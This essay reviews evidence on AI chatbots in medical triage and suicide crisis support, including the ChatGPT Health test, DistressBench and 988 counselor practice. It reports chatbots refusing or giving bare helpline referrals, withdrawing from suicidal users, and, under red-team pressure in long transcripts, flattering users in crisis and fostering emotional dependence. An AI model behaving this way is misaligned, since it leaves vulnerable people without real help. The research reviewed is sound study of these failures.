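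Over-triage can also do harm. An ambulance sent to a man with heartburn isn't available for someone having a stroke nearby. People who have spent a night in an emergency department unnecessarily may ignore the advice next time. The only way to reduce both errors together is to learn more about the patient, through better questions or a physical examination.

### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. A month later, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, published a test of its triage in *Nature Medicine*.

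Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes how researchers tested AI triage. They wrote 60 cases from 21 medical specialties, and three physicians set the correct urgency for each using guidelines from 56 medical societies. The researchers presented each case in 16 versions, for a total of 960 exchanges, changing details such as the patient's race or gender, whether somebody played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had insurance.

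ChatGPT Health handled textbook emergencies such as strokes well, but it under-triaged 51.6 percent of the cases that the physicians considered emergencies. In one asthma case, it mentioned early warning signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting. It also told 64 percent of the patients who only needed rest at home to do more, such as book a doctor's appointment, although it sent none of them to an emergency room, Healthcare Brew (2026) reports.

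The researchers also worried about ChatGPT Health's crisis banners, which were supposed to show the 988 number when a user seemed at high risk of suicide. The banners appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when users described specific plans to harm themselves. Choosing when to show a banner is a small triage decision, and here the priorities seem to have been reversed. Showing one in every conversation about suicide would annoy some users, but it would at least reach the people in most danger.

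An OpenAI spokesperson objected to the method, telling Healthcare Brew that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, OpenAI also said that the product is built for follow-up questions rather than a verdict on a single message, and that only a limited number of users had access while the company worked on its safety.

### What the 51.6 percent consists of

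This objection has independent support. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined the data that the Mount Sinai team had released. Only four of the 60 cases counted as clear emergencies. Two were asthma attacks and two were diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. Each case had 16 versions, so the well-known percentage represents 33 of 64 replies, and 28 of those 33 were about asthma. A physician who audited some of the answers for the new study did not agree that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department at once.

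The researchers then gave the same 60 cases to six frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The original test had told the chatbot to pick one of four letters, from A for staying at home to D for going to the emergency department now, and not to ask questions. Under those instructions, the six models under-triaged the four emergency cases in 17 percent of their answers. When the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might describe them and let the models reply in ordinary prose, the figure rose to 50 percent. When they kept the patient's wording but required a single-letter answer, it fell to 21 percent.

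Every "miss" in prose came from a reply that told the patient to get care the same day. The graders, which were also AI models, had to fit that advice onto the four-point scale, and they scored it as C, care within 24 to 48 hours. For ketoacidosis, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't measure them. Across all 60 cases, 60 percent of the prose replies made the urgency depend on information the model didn't yet have.

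A good triage nurse asks what she can before she recommends a level of care, and keeps "if this happens, go in" for changes that may come later. When a chatbot puts a triage question after an "if", it leaves part of the triage to a sick person, who may not own a ketone meter or may be too confused to use one. Only 37 percent of the replies asked the patient a direct question. A chatbot might well ask more and decide better over several messages, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues call a test that allows such an exchange the most important missing experiment in the field.

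The original result is therefore weaker than it seemed, but the replication doesn't rule out problems with ChatGPT Health. The researchers tested the models directly and had no access to the product in their region, so they could not check whether its crisis banners had improved.

Psychiatric emergencies are arguably a harder test because despair can't be measured the way blood sugar can. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, wrote 112 psychiatric cases with the help of an AI model and gave each chatbot all the relevant facts in one message. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5 percent, and in all 23 they still advised an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. They often identified that the person was getting much worse but assigned the lower level of urgency because there was no active suicidal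 intent or current violence. They also reported high confidence in all of these mistakes, so a user couldn't have told them from the correct answers.

Of the chatbots' 786 wrong answers, 97 percent were too urgent. When a person needed an assessment within a week, the chatbots chose that level only about a fifth of the time. The clinicians who rated the same cases agreed with one another in just 63 percent of comparisons, so some of the errors are matters of opinion, but that disagreement can't explain why nearly all of them were too urgent.

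*OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that OpenEvidence, an AI tool for physicians, leaned towards caution. Chatbots that over-triage resemble NHS Pathways in their caution, but an NHS 111 clinician can ring the patient back and lower the urgency, and nobody does this for users of an ordinary chatbot.

### When the AI is the better diagnostician

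In October 2026, Microsoft AI announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* that an AI system called MAI-DxO had done far better than physicians at diagnosing difficult cases. The system uses several AI agents that work on a case somewhat like a panel of doctors. It starts with limited information, asks questions, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as the results arrive.

A study published in *Science* tested MAI-DxO, Microsoft's AI diagnostic system, on 304 cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, which is known for publishing hard ones. MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83 percent of them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians got 36 percent right with textbooks and online references, and 22 percent without. On a second set of more typical emergency department cases, the AI scored 80 percent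 and the physicians scored 47 percent.

Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) notes that the physicians were generalists working alone, and a hospital would normally bring in specialists for cases like the first set. This matters less for the ordinary emergency cases, where the gap was still 33 points. In April, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston also reported testing an OpenAI model on real cases that the hospital's emergency department had already treated. The model matched and often outperformed doctors at stages from triage to admission (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026).

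MAI-DxO's results make it hard to argue that AI systems must not diagnose solely because they aren't good enough at it. However, those results may not apply to a general chatbot, and nobody has yet shown that patients do better when MAI-DxO is used on real hospital cases.

However, a helper can be good at diagnosis and still misjudge how long a problem can wait. In the psychiatric test, chatbots identified a severe deterioration but chose the lower urgency level.

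### What remains of the rule

NHS 111 health advisors may not diagnose callers, largely because they lack the skills to do so. A physician answering the same line may be an excellent diagnostician, so the rule would need a different basis for her, such as the fact that she can't take a heart tracing by telephone.

The same is true of an AI system. MAI-DxO could order tests and read the results because the simulation supplied them, but a person at home has no laboratory. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that six models, answering in prose, chose an acceptable level of urgency 85 percent of the time when the case included measurements such as vital signs or blood results, and 73 percent of the time when it contained only symptoms and history. The models were equally capable in both conditions but had less information in the second. AI systems will have more information as people share photographs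 of rashes and readings from watches and home monitors, but some dangerous conditions will still need an examination.

A diagnosis also needs follow-up. A family doctor who says "probably a virus" expects to hear from the patient if the fever lasts, and can then change the diagnosis. An ordinary chatbot has no information about the outcome unless the user returns to report it, and a user who was wrongly reassured may be unable to return.

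A doctor's diagnosis also has the authority to get a patient a prescription, an operation or time off work, and a license makes the doctor answerable for it. An AI company could accept comparable responsibility, and laws on unlicensed practice may push some companies to do so, but a high score in a simulation doesn't make a company answerable for its AI's diagnoses.

These are good reasons for an assistant not to present its opinion as a settled diagnosis, but it should still say what might be wrong. A user who asks whether chest pain could be a heart attack deserves a straight answer. Naming a possible cause can also help people act, as explaining the purpose of CPR seemed to do with reluctant callers. For example, telling someone "This could be your heart, and only a hospital can check" gives them a reason to call an ambulance.

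A narrower rule would fit an AI assistant better. It can name a serious possibility to explain why someone should get care quickly, but it should ask the questions that would reveal a dangerous cause before it tells someone to wait because a harmless one is likely. It should tell the man of 54 that he needs an ambulance, even if it rates indigestion as more likely. It can tell the man of 28 whose chest hurts only when he coughs that a strained muscle is a plausible cause, and list the signs that should make him call for help. An assistant can follow this rule with its current abilities if its developer trains it to ask before it reassures, and tests that it does.

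An AI system would need an institution behind it to go further and diagnose people. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO while physicians evaluate them independently. The hospital can examine these patients, run tests and see them again. If the results are good, it might reasonably allow the system to diagnose some of its patients. That permission would not extend to the same system advising a stranger at home, whom nobody has examined or will call the next morning.

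## What does a crisis counselor do before referring anyone, and should a chatbot do the same?

A crisis counselor first has to get the person talking about their own safety, and a referral comes later in the conversation, if at all. A triage nurse has usually finished once the caller knows where to go and how soon, but a counselor who gave out a clinic's number after two minutes would have skipped most of the job. Many people who contact the 988 Lifeline already know that doctors and therapists exist. Some have tried them, and others are too ashamed or exhausted to try.

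The network calls this active engagement. 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)* defines it as what counselors deliberately do to connect with a person and build an alliance in which the person can help secure their own safety. The assessment depends on that alliance because people may not tell the whole truth about suicide to someone who seems to be filling in a form. The safety plan also depends on it because the person has to carry out the plan after the conversation ends.

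### The safety assessment

According to 988 Lifeline's *Research and Evaluation*, the current policy dates from 2022 and replaced two older sets of rules, one on assessing risk and one on helping callers in immediate danger. It divides the conversation into three phases.

First, the counselor connects with the person and checks that they are safe enough to talk. The counselor asks everyone whether they have had thoughts of suicide in the past few days, including today, and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. Counselors may reword these questions if the answers give them the same information. 988 Lifeline recommends asking both within about five minutes, or within five to seven messages in a text or chat. The question about self-harm is the more urgent one because someone who has already hurt themselves may need an ambulance before anything else.

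Research from clinical settings has found that asking someone directly about suicide does not cause suicidal thoughts, as people sometimes worry it will, and may reduce them (cited in Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025, *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*).

In the second phase, the counselor listens to the person's story and asks about whatever it leaves out on four subjects: desire, intent, capability and buffers. Desire is how much the person wants to die, which often comes with hopelessness or a feeling of being a burden. Intent is whether they mean to act and whether they have a plan. Capability is anything that makes an attempt more possible, such as an earlier attempt, heavy drinking or having the means at hand. Buffers are whatever holds the person back, such as a child, a friend, a religious belief or being unsure about dying.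 Someone with desire, intent and capability who may act very soon is at imminent risk, and the counselor must act urgently, with the person's cooperation if at all possible.

The counselor and the person in crisis then make a safety plan, ideally in writing. It covers warning signs, ways of coping, distractions, personal and professional contacts who can help, and how to make the surroundings safer. In the third phase, the counselor wraps up and offers a follow-up conversation. According to 988 Lifeline, a 2015 review found that 91 percent of 134 crisis centers provided some kind of follow-up.

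Suppose a man texts 988 at one in the morning that his wife has left and he can't see the point of anything. The counselor writes back about the separation and asks how tonight has been. A few messages later, she asks whether he has been thinking about suicide. He has, most evenings this week, but he has done nothing to hurt himself today. She asks whether he means to act on it, whether he has tried before and whether he has been drinking. He says he has no plan for tonight, the evenings when he drinks alone are the worst, and his brother lives ten minutes away.

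They agree that he will text his brother now and sleep at his brother's house tomorrow. Anything he has thought of using will go there too. He will call his doctor on Monday, and he will text 988 again if the thoughts get stronger. The doctor is a useful referral, but only one part of the plan. If the counselor had opened with the doctor's number, she would not have heard about the brother, who is the only person on the list he can reach before Monday.

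### What counselors did when researchers listened in

To learn what crisis counselors do in practice, Brian Mishara and colleagues silently monitored 2,611 calls to 14 American centers in the mid-2000s. *Comparing Models of Helper Behavior to Actual Practice in Telephone Crisis Intervention* (2007) reports that most of the help consisted of active listening and collaborative problem-solving. Quality varied greatly between centers, and counselors did not systematically assess the risk of suicide.

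A second paper from the project covered 1,431 calls. Joiner (2007), arguing for the network's first standards on risk assessment, summarizes it as finding that changes in callers' emotions or thinking during a call were for the better overall. But suicidal urgency fell in only 16 percent of callers, stayed the same in 76 percent and got worse in 8 percent, according to the paper's figures as cited in *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved*, a study of counselor training at a chat helpline. Callers did better when the helper was supportive, made good contact and worked on the problem with them.

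Even with standards in place, some responders still left out questions about risk. RAND researchers later rated 241 calls at ten Californian hotlines. Most responders established good rapport, and nearly half of the callers were less distressed by the end. But RAND's *Suicide Prevention Hotlines in California* found that centers differed considerably in how consistently responders asked about current suicide risk, past thoughts and past attempts. A comparison of chatbots with crisis lines should therefore look at what counselors do as well as the written policy.

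The closest thing to an experiment is a trial that Madelyn Gould and colleagues published in 2013. It tested Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training (ASIST), a two-day workshop, by randomizing when 17 Lifeline centers received it and monitoring 1,507 calls. Callers who reached an ASIST-trained counselor were more likely to seem less depressed, less suicidal, less overwhelmed and more hopeful by the end of the call. The training did not make risk assessments more complete. The improvement was associated with other things counselors did, such as exploring the caller's reasons for living and the friends or relatives they could turn to. This is decent evidence that what counselors do before referring a caller matters. It doesn't show that calling is better than not calling, because everyone in the trial reached a counselor.

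### Do the lines work?

Nobody has run a randomized trial of crisis lines themselves, because researchers would have to leave some suicidal callers without an answer. Most studies instead measure people before and after a call, or ask them about it later. *Intervention among Suicidal Men*, a paper on telephone crisis support, cites a review of 18 studies. That review found that the lines can reduce imminent risk during the call, but it criticized the studies' designs and outcome measures. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a more recent review, covers nine studies of telephone lines. All nine report less suicidal distress afterwards, though they measure it in very different ways.

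Some of those measures make crisis lines look more effective than they are. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, describes a study of 646 calls to the Veterans Crisis Line in which 84 percent ended favorably, meaning that the responder resolved the problem or referred the caller to a local provider. But *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2014) found that only about half of the callers who received a mental health referral used it. Some didn't because they lacked health insurance, and others because they didn't think their problem needed treatment. Neither crisis lines nor chatbots should count a referral as a good outcome if the person never uses it.

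The most direct recent evidence comes from Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*. They interviewed 437 suicidal adults who had called one of 12 centers in 2020 and 2021, on average 13 days after the call. Nearly 98 percent said the call had helped, and 88.1 percent said it had stopped them from killing themselves. Callers who felt the counselor had connected with them, solved problems with them and attended to their safety were much more likely to say so.

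These percentages are probably too high for callers in general. Counselors asked callers for permission at the end of the call, which excluded people who had hung up in anger, and they did not ask anyone who needed emergency services. About a quarter of those asked refused. Callers who felt better may also have remembered the counselor more kindly, which would produce the same link between good counseling and good results. SAMHSA paid for the study through Vibrant, which runs the network and employs one of the authors. Even so, if the service were useless, it would take a great deal of bias for nearly nine in ten of these callers to credit it with keeping them alive.

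The benefit may not last without more help. *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (Gould and colleagues, 2007) assessed 1,085 suicidal callers during their calls and reached 380 of them again within three weeks. Callers became less suicidal during the call, and their hopelessness and psychological pain kept falling afterward. But their intent to die did not fall further, and 43.2 percent of those reached had had suicidal thoughts again. These findings are a good reason for the follow-up conversations that 988 centers now have to offer.

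Two findings bear more directly on chatbots. First, counselors report that active engagement works even in the most dangerous calls. In 491 calls where the counselor judged the risk imminent, Gould and Lake found that counselors got the caller to collaborate in staying safe 76.4 percent of the time. Second, typing seems to be enough for many people. In earlier surveys that Gould and colleagues review, two-thirds of suicidal users of the Lifeline's chat service found it helpful, and nearly half said they were less suicidal by the end. A counselor on chat can't use her voice or hear the other person crying, so she relies on text much as a chatbot does.

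### The case for staying in the conversation

Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, argue that some AI companies have deliberately made their chatbots skip the steps a counselor takes before referring anyone. These chatbots readily answer someone who asks how to feel less sad, but respond to a more dangerous question with a refusal or a standard helpline referral. The essay attributes this to legal liability, because a court can find little to blame a company for if its chatbot says little about suicide. A teenager who has just told someone about their distress for the first time may take the standard reply as a brush-off and not reach out again.

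The essay doesn't prove a company's motive for showing a helpline number, which might be a sincere belief that a trained human will do better. But a reply that drives someone away does the same damage whatever the motive, so the argument doesn't depend on it.

Kaveladze and colleagues propose the community helper, or gatekeeper, as an alternative model for chatbots. Suicide prevention programs have long trained teachers, religious leaders and others without clinical qualifications to notice warning signs, ask about them, calm the person and connect them with support. A chatbot in this role would ask directly about risk and respond in proportion to the answer. It would stay supportive before and during a referral, and work out with the user which next step is realistic. If the user wanted, it could help write a safety plan or rehearse a call to a crisis line. It would also tell the user that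 trained humans are more reliable, and recommend emergency care when necessary, even if the user objected.

The role of community helper suits a chatbot better than that of counselor, because it doesn't require a license or the power to send anyone. The comparison is weaker in another respect. A chatbot can imitate what a teacher says, but the teacher will also see the pupil again tomorrow, may know the parents, and can walk with the pupil to the school nurse.

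Several of the essay's authors worked at Microsoft, which sells a chatbot, and two work at LivingWorks, the company behind ASIST. The essay suggests protecting developers from liability if they can show that they follow agreed guidelines, which would benefit Microsoft. The proposal covers only adults and older adolescents.

### The case for stopping

Critics say that in long conversations with vulnerable people, chatbots have agreed too readily, including with harmful ideas, users have come to depend on them, and safeguards have weakened over weeks. If so, telling a chatbot to "stay and engage" would prolong the kind of conversation it handles worst.

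Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that her family later found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with a ChatGPT "therapist" named Harry. Her human therapist had not known that she was suicidal. ChatGPT had recommended 988, though it is unclear whether she ever contacted it. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes that the chatbot kept her from opening up to other people. Nobody can test that belief now, but there is a real danger that someone who has told a chatbot everything will feel less need to tell anyone else.

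Reiley and her husband chose not to sue, but other families have, claiming that chatbots led their relatives to suicide or supported them in it. The family of Zane Shamblin, who died in 2025, is suing OpenAI and asks the court to make ChatGPT end a conversation automatically when self-harm or suicide comes up.

A rule like that is practical because a regulator can easily check whether a conversation ended, while checking whether it went well takes experts, who disagree. The rule would also prevent the worst cases, in which a chatbot encourages someone over many hours. And it fits what Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, told NPR, which is that a person who intends to die needs a human who is trained in risk assessment and has the tools to get them into care.

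Ending the chat does not connect the user to that human, however. Dispatchers have a rule against ending calls too early because a caller may have nobody else, and the same is true of many people who type to a chatbot at night. If the chat closes when a user types "suicide", the user also learns not to use the word next time.

Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "engagement". 988 trains counselors to engage people so that they can make a plan and then end the conversation, which succeeds if, for example, the person leaves to sleep at his brother's house. A consumer app may measure engagement by how long people stay and how often they return, and critics of AI companions mostly object to this second kind. A chatbot could practice the first kind without the second, but only if its developer trained it to end such conversations.

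### What DistressBench measured

The best data on how current chatbots behave come from *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Scale AI, a company that tests AI models and supplies data for them. Licensed clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side of 718 English conversations about suicide and self-harm. The user sends one message in 299 of them and three in nearly all the others. The model under test writes every reply.

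Each conversation has its own checklist of 6 to 20 criteria, weighted from 1 to 20. A language model drafted most of the checklists from the clinicians' notes, and the clinicians reworded 88.5 percent of the drafted criteria and added many more. The score is the combined weight of the criteria that the final reply meets, divided by the total weight of the checklist. If a checklist had only two criteria, acknowledging the user's pain (weight 12) and giving the 988 number (weight 18), a reply that did only the first would score 12 out of 30, or 40 percent.

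The researchers ran 25 models three times each. The best, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4 percent, and the median model 71.4 percent. Replies that the clinicians had written or edited with the checklist in front of them scored 98.7 percent, which shows that a reply can meet the criteria but not how well a human counselor would do.

| What the criteria cover | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
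| Avoiding shaming or lecturing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognizing the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Pointing to suitable resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalation: steps that reduce distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Disclaimers: not a clinician, no substitute for care | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The disclaimer score is the lowest, but it is less important than it seems. The drafting model automatically added a disclaimer criterion to every checklist, and clinicians then cut that criterion to about 5 percent of the total weight.

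De-escalation is more important. It comes after the counselor expresses sympathy and before they give a number to call, and it helps the person get through the next hour. The median model gets less than half of the credit for de-escalation. Rein and colleagues note that several models pass over 85 percent of the compassion criteria and under half of those for de-escalation, so their replies express sympathy but do little to help the person through the crisis. Scores were about the same whether the user was thinking about suicide, planning it or already acting on it.

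The results only partly support the view that chatbots refuse and refer users elsewhere. Most of these models did not refuse, even when the user's intent to do harm was explicit. Kaveladze and colleagues may be describing older systems, or filters that companies add to their products. The models' more common fault is to offer sympathy and a referral without much help in between, which is close to the fault the essay wants to fix.

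### What the 35.3 percent means

The benchmark's best-known figure is the "recognition-action gap". In 35.3 percent of the conversations where a model met all the criteria for recognizing the crisis, its final reply missed at least one criterion about resources.

Most of the conversations in the gap offered some route to human help, so the gap does not mean that chatbots leave a third of suicidal users without help. Rein and colleagues examined a random sample of 200 of these conversations and found that 94.5 percent offered such a route, and 77 percent named a crisis line or emergency service. Another 5.5 percent offered no route at all, and 8 percent offered none that was adequate to the risk. If the conversations outside the gap all offered a route, about 2 percent of users whose crisis the model recognized got no route to a human. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health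 Crisis* (Nix, 2026), a TIME article, gives a worse impression in its summary, which says that chatbots "frequently fail to refer users to resources".

The replies in the gap were mostly too general. The clinician had asked for a particular service or safety step, and the model had said something like "talk to someone you trust". The scoring rule also widens the gap, because judges looked only at the final reply. In 21 percent of the longer conversations in the sample, the model had offered a route to help earlier and didn't repeat it. That isn't always a mistake, since a counselor who has just given someone a phone number doesn't put it into every message, and the user can scroll up.

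The two percent figure doesn't support the idea that chatbots mainly need to refer more. Two percent of a very large group is still many people, though, and some of the missing precision could matter a lot.

In a further test, the researchers showed models their own incomplete reply next to one that met the missing criterion, without revealing the criterion. The models usually rated their own reply as better. When the researchers revealed the criterion, the models could nearly always tell which reply met it. An inability to tell the difference therefore doesn't explain most of these omissions, which may come from training that favors a certain kind of reply. When the missing material was resources, 39.4 percent of the models' written justifications defended leaving them out. The test can't show whether the models or the clinicians judged better.

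### How far to trust AI judges

Three AI models decided by majority vote whether each reply met each criterion. On a sample of 75 conversations, their verdicts agreed with those of three clinicians at a kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The clinicians agreed with one another at 0.64. All three judges were also among the models being tested, but excluding judges made by the same company as the model being scored revealed no meaningful favoritism. A different panel of judges lowered the median score to 66.6 percent but ranked the models almost identically.

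The judges are therefore good at applying the checklist, but it is much less certain that a high score means a good reply. When the clinicians said which replies they would send to a person in distress, they hardly agreed with each other, and their answers were only weakly related to the scores.

A longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion, and Muse Spark 1.2 typically wrote 747 words, against 320 for the median model. Adjusting for length moved it from first place to seventh, though the adjustment is probably too harsh because a safety plan takes up space. Still, a reply that long is hard to read for someone in despair. People with mental health conditions told Purohit and Heuer (2026), in *A Conditional Companion*, that long blocks of text overwhelmed them, especially when they were anxious. A counselor on chat would spread the same content over twenty short messages and adjust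 it to the person's answers.

A model gains little from asking a good question in DistressBench, because the user's messages are fixed in advance and don't change in response. The benchmark also has no separate category for asking directly about suicide, which is the first thing a 988 counselor must do.

### Do chatbots get worse, or withdraw, as a conversation goes on?

Scores were lower in the three-message conversations (68.5 percent) than for single messages (74.2 percent). This is consistent with safeguards weakening as a conversation goes on, but the three-message conversations may have been harder, and they were still short.

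Rein and colleagues provide 20 transcripts of long conversations, each with about 40 exchanges. Testers tried to push one small Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, into bad behavior and succeeded in 18. In 15 of the transcripts the model flattered or agreed with the user during a crisis, and in 10 it encouraged emotional dependence. These were deliberate attacks on a single model, so they don't show how often this happens to ordinary users. But they confirm that a model that passes short tests can still fail in the ways the critics describe.

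Judd and colleagues found nearly the opposite problem. They had 43 American therapists and trainees play fictional clients in typed conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open model from 2025. In each conversation, the client disclosed seven risk factors one after another, such as hopelessness, a past suicide attempt or a stressful event. After every reply, the therapist marked whether the model had named the risk, shown empathy, encouraged the client to seek support, named a specific resource and invited the client to say more.

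Across 829 replies, the model nearly always showed empathy and told the client to seek support, but it invited the client to continue only 14 percent of the time. By the seventh disclosure, an invitation was about a sixth as likely as at the first, although the model had become more likely to acknowledge the risk. It seems to have recognized the danger and responded by politely closing the subject, as though it had learned that this was the right way to answer a suicidal person.

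Judd and colleagues call this "withdrawal" and warn that users may experience it as stigma. They didn't study real users, so this is a plausible guess. They also tested only one model, roughly comparable to OpenAI's old GPT-4o mini, and current models may behave differently. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) audited five other models of that generation and found that formulaic replies were common there too, and that all five handled indirect signs of risk poorly.

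DistressBench accidentally tested automatic stopping. Claude Fable 5, accessed through the researchers' own connection, returned a blank final reply in 7.5 percent of its runs. A filter between the model and the researchers was apparently blocking the text, though they could not tell whose it was, and people using the Claude app may never have encountered it. The filter reacted to anger rather than danger, blanking 34.2 percent of final replies in conversations where the user was becoming increasingly agitated but only 0.8 percent where the user was planning suicide. A rule that ends conversations would also need a detector, and one like this would cut off distressed people almost at random while letting the most dangerous conversations continue.

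### What users did, and what they say they would do

In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, 53 Americans described a time they turned to a chatbot in a crisis. Afterwards, 60 percent did something clinicians would encourage: 22 percent used a coping skill the chatbot had suggested, 20 percent sought professional care and 18 percent talked to a friend or relative. None reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending it. One respondent, frustrated that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", eventually went to sleep.

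This is the best support for the community helper idea, and it is weak. The respondents had volunteered through a mental health charity's website and newsletter, and most had been satisfied with the chatbot. Only four had been actively suicidal at the time, so most may not have needed a crisis line. Nobody knows how many would have called a friend anyway. The survey also couldn't include anyone who had died.

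The 20 British users whom Purohit and Heuer interviewed sound more like the critics. All had mental health conditions and had used chatbots for support, and many valued them for everyday worries or loneliness. They wanted a person for a real crisis. One said that, if actively suicidal, "I would need immediate help and support from a human." Still, they asked companies for safeguards and clear routes to help rather than a ban on the subject. One had found it very helpful when ChatGPT suggested calling a doctor after the user mentioned feeling really low.

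The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The British users were mostly predicting, in a calm interview, what they would do in a crisis, and people in a crisis often act differently than they predicted. OpenAI's own estimate implies that very many of them tell ChatGPT about it. A chatbot has to be ready for people who turn to it even though they know a human would be better.

### What a chatbot should do first

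The evidence favors staying in the conversation to do a few specific things. A chatbot that sees signs of suicidal thinking should ask about it early and directly, including whether the person has already done something to harm themselves. If they have, it should give the emergency number before anything else and urge them to have someone come to them. If they haven't, it has time to ask what has made tonight so bad, what has helped before and who is nearby. It should mention 988 early on and again when the person seems more ready, but not in every message.

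A chatbot can write most of a safety plan with the user, but it needs to take particular care when asking about means of suicide. A counselor asks about them so that the person can put them out of reach. A chatbot must ask only for that purpose and never let the question turn into a discussion of methods.

Developers should use the critics' evidence to decide how the conversation develops. The chatbot has to stop agreeing, role-playing and being endlessly available, and a developer can make it do so without closing the chat. Kaveladze and colleagues imagine a chatbot that has spent months in character as a zany alien friend when the user becomes suicidal. They worry that dropping the character would be jarring and that keeping it would be inappropriate. Dropping it looks like the smaller risk. The chatbot should then work towards an ending that involves another person. An expert interviewed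 for *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* suggested asking whether there is a place or person the user can go to tomorrow, which is a good question for a chatbot that can't ring back to check.

Nobody has yet shown that this does more good than a short message with a phone number. Unlike the crisis lines, AI companies could find out fairly ethically. They could give every user in danger the number and randomly give half of them the longer conversation as well. They would then measure whether the person reached another person that night or the next day, not how long they kept typing.

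## Should an AI assistant say what it is and what it cannot do?

Someone who tells a stranger about suicidal thoughts has to judge quickly whether the stranger can help, so crisis counselors say early what they can do. Mental Health Minnesota, a center that answers 988 texts and chats, instructs its counselors to tell the person that they "are trained to do this type of work". According to its policy, this is meant to show a suicidal person that the counselor will be able to give the help they need. Counselors are to do this in the first step of the conversation, when they are also to be warm and praise the person for making contact. The list for that step doesn't include telling the person what counselors can't do.

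Other services mention a limit when people might expect something they won't get. The NHS tells people who use 111 online that they won't receive a diagnosis, because anyone who answers a long series of medical questions would expect one. The nurse in TriageLogic's example sends Paula to an emergency room without adding that this isn't a diagnosis. By contrast, the dispatcher who refused to give a frightened mother medical advice stated a real limit but gave her nothing to do.

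A limit is therefore most worth mentioning when it affects what the person should do next. People debating chatbots often miss this because they treat several different statements as one "disclaimer".

### Three statements that people confuse

"I am an AI" states the assistant's identity. "This is not medical advice" and "I'm not a doctor" are general disclaimers. "I can't call anyone or see where you are" states an operational limit. In terms of scope of practice, a general disclaimer is mostly about what the assistant has the authority to do, while an operational limit is about what it has the means to do.

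*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), a study of chatbots' replies to suicidal users, separates these statements more finely than most research does. Its coding scheme has separate labels for replies in which the chatbot says it isn't human, isn't qualified, can't be present, can't check on the user tomorrow or can't call emergency services. Coders also record whether the chatbot pairs the limit with a reason to get help from someone else.

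Suppose a woman has hurt herself and is typing to a chatbot. She has mentioned her street and half believes that the company has alerted somebody, so she hasn't called an ambulance. "I can't send anyone" is the statement most likely to change what she does, because it corrects that belief. She almost certainly knows already that she is talking to an AI, and "This is not medical advice" gives her no reason to act differently.

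Telling users that nobody is coming could also have the wrong effect, because a user who doesn't want anyone to come may be relieved. The chatbot should therefore state this limit as part of asking the person to get help, and it has no reason to mention it to someone who is only sad. The table gives a bad and a better version of each statement.

| Statement | Bad version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
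| Identity | "As an AI, I have no feelings and can't understand what you're going through." | "I'm an AI, not a person. Let's work out who could be with you tonight." |
| General disclaimer | "This is not medical advice. Please consult a healthcare professional." | "I can't examine you, so I can't rule out a heart attack. Call an ambulance now." |
| Operational limit | "I am unable to contact emergency services." | "I can't send help or see where you are. Call 911 now and put the phone on speaker." |

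The better disclaimer is almost a triage instruction. It explains why a chatbot's opinion isn't enough in this case and what the user should do about it.

*CompanionSafe* (2026), a safety test for companion chatbots, includes a good example of an operational limit. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna plays Sam Hardy, a blunt neighbor. The user has lost his savings after a flood, is too proud to line up at the relief center, and wants Sam to handle it for him. The model replies that it is not "a warm body with a clipboard" and tells him to ask the county whether someone else may go with written authorization. When he insists that he can see Sam's truck through the window, the model still says it is not there and keeps suggesting things he can do.

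An assistant that says only that it can't do something, like the bad version in the table, tends to end the conversation. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) reports that students returned less when ChatGPT told them it couldn't do something. The wording may not be the cause, because students whose tasks ChatGPT couldn't do had less reason to return anyway. Still, companies that want people to come back have a commercial reason to remove such messages, including the ones that a person in danger needs.

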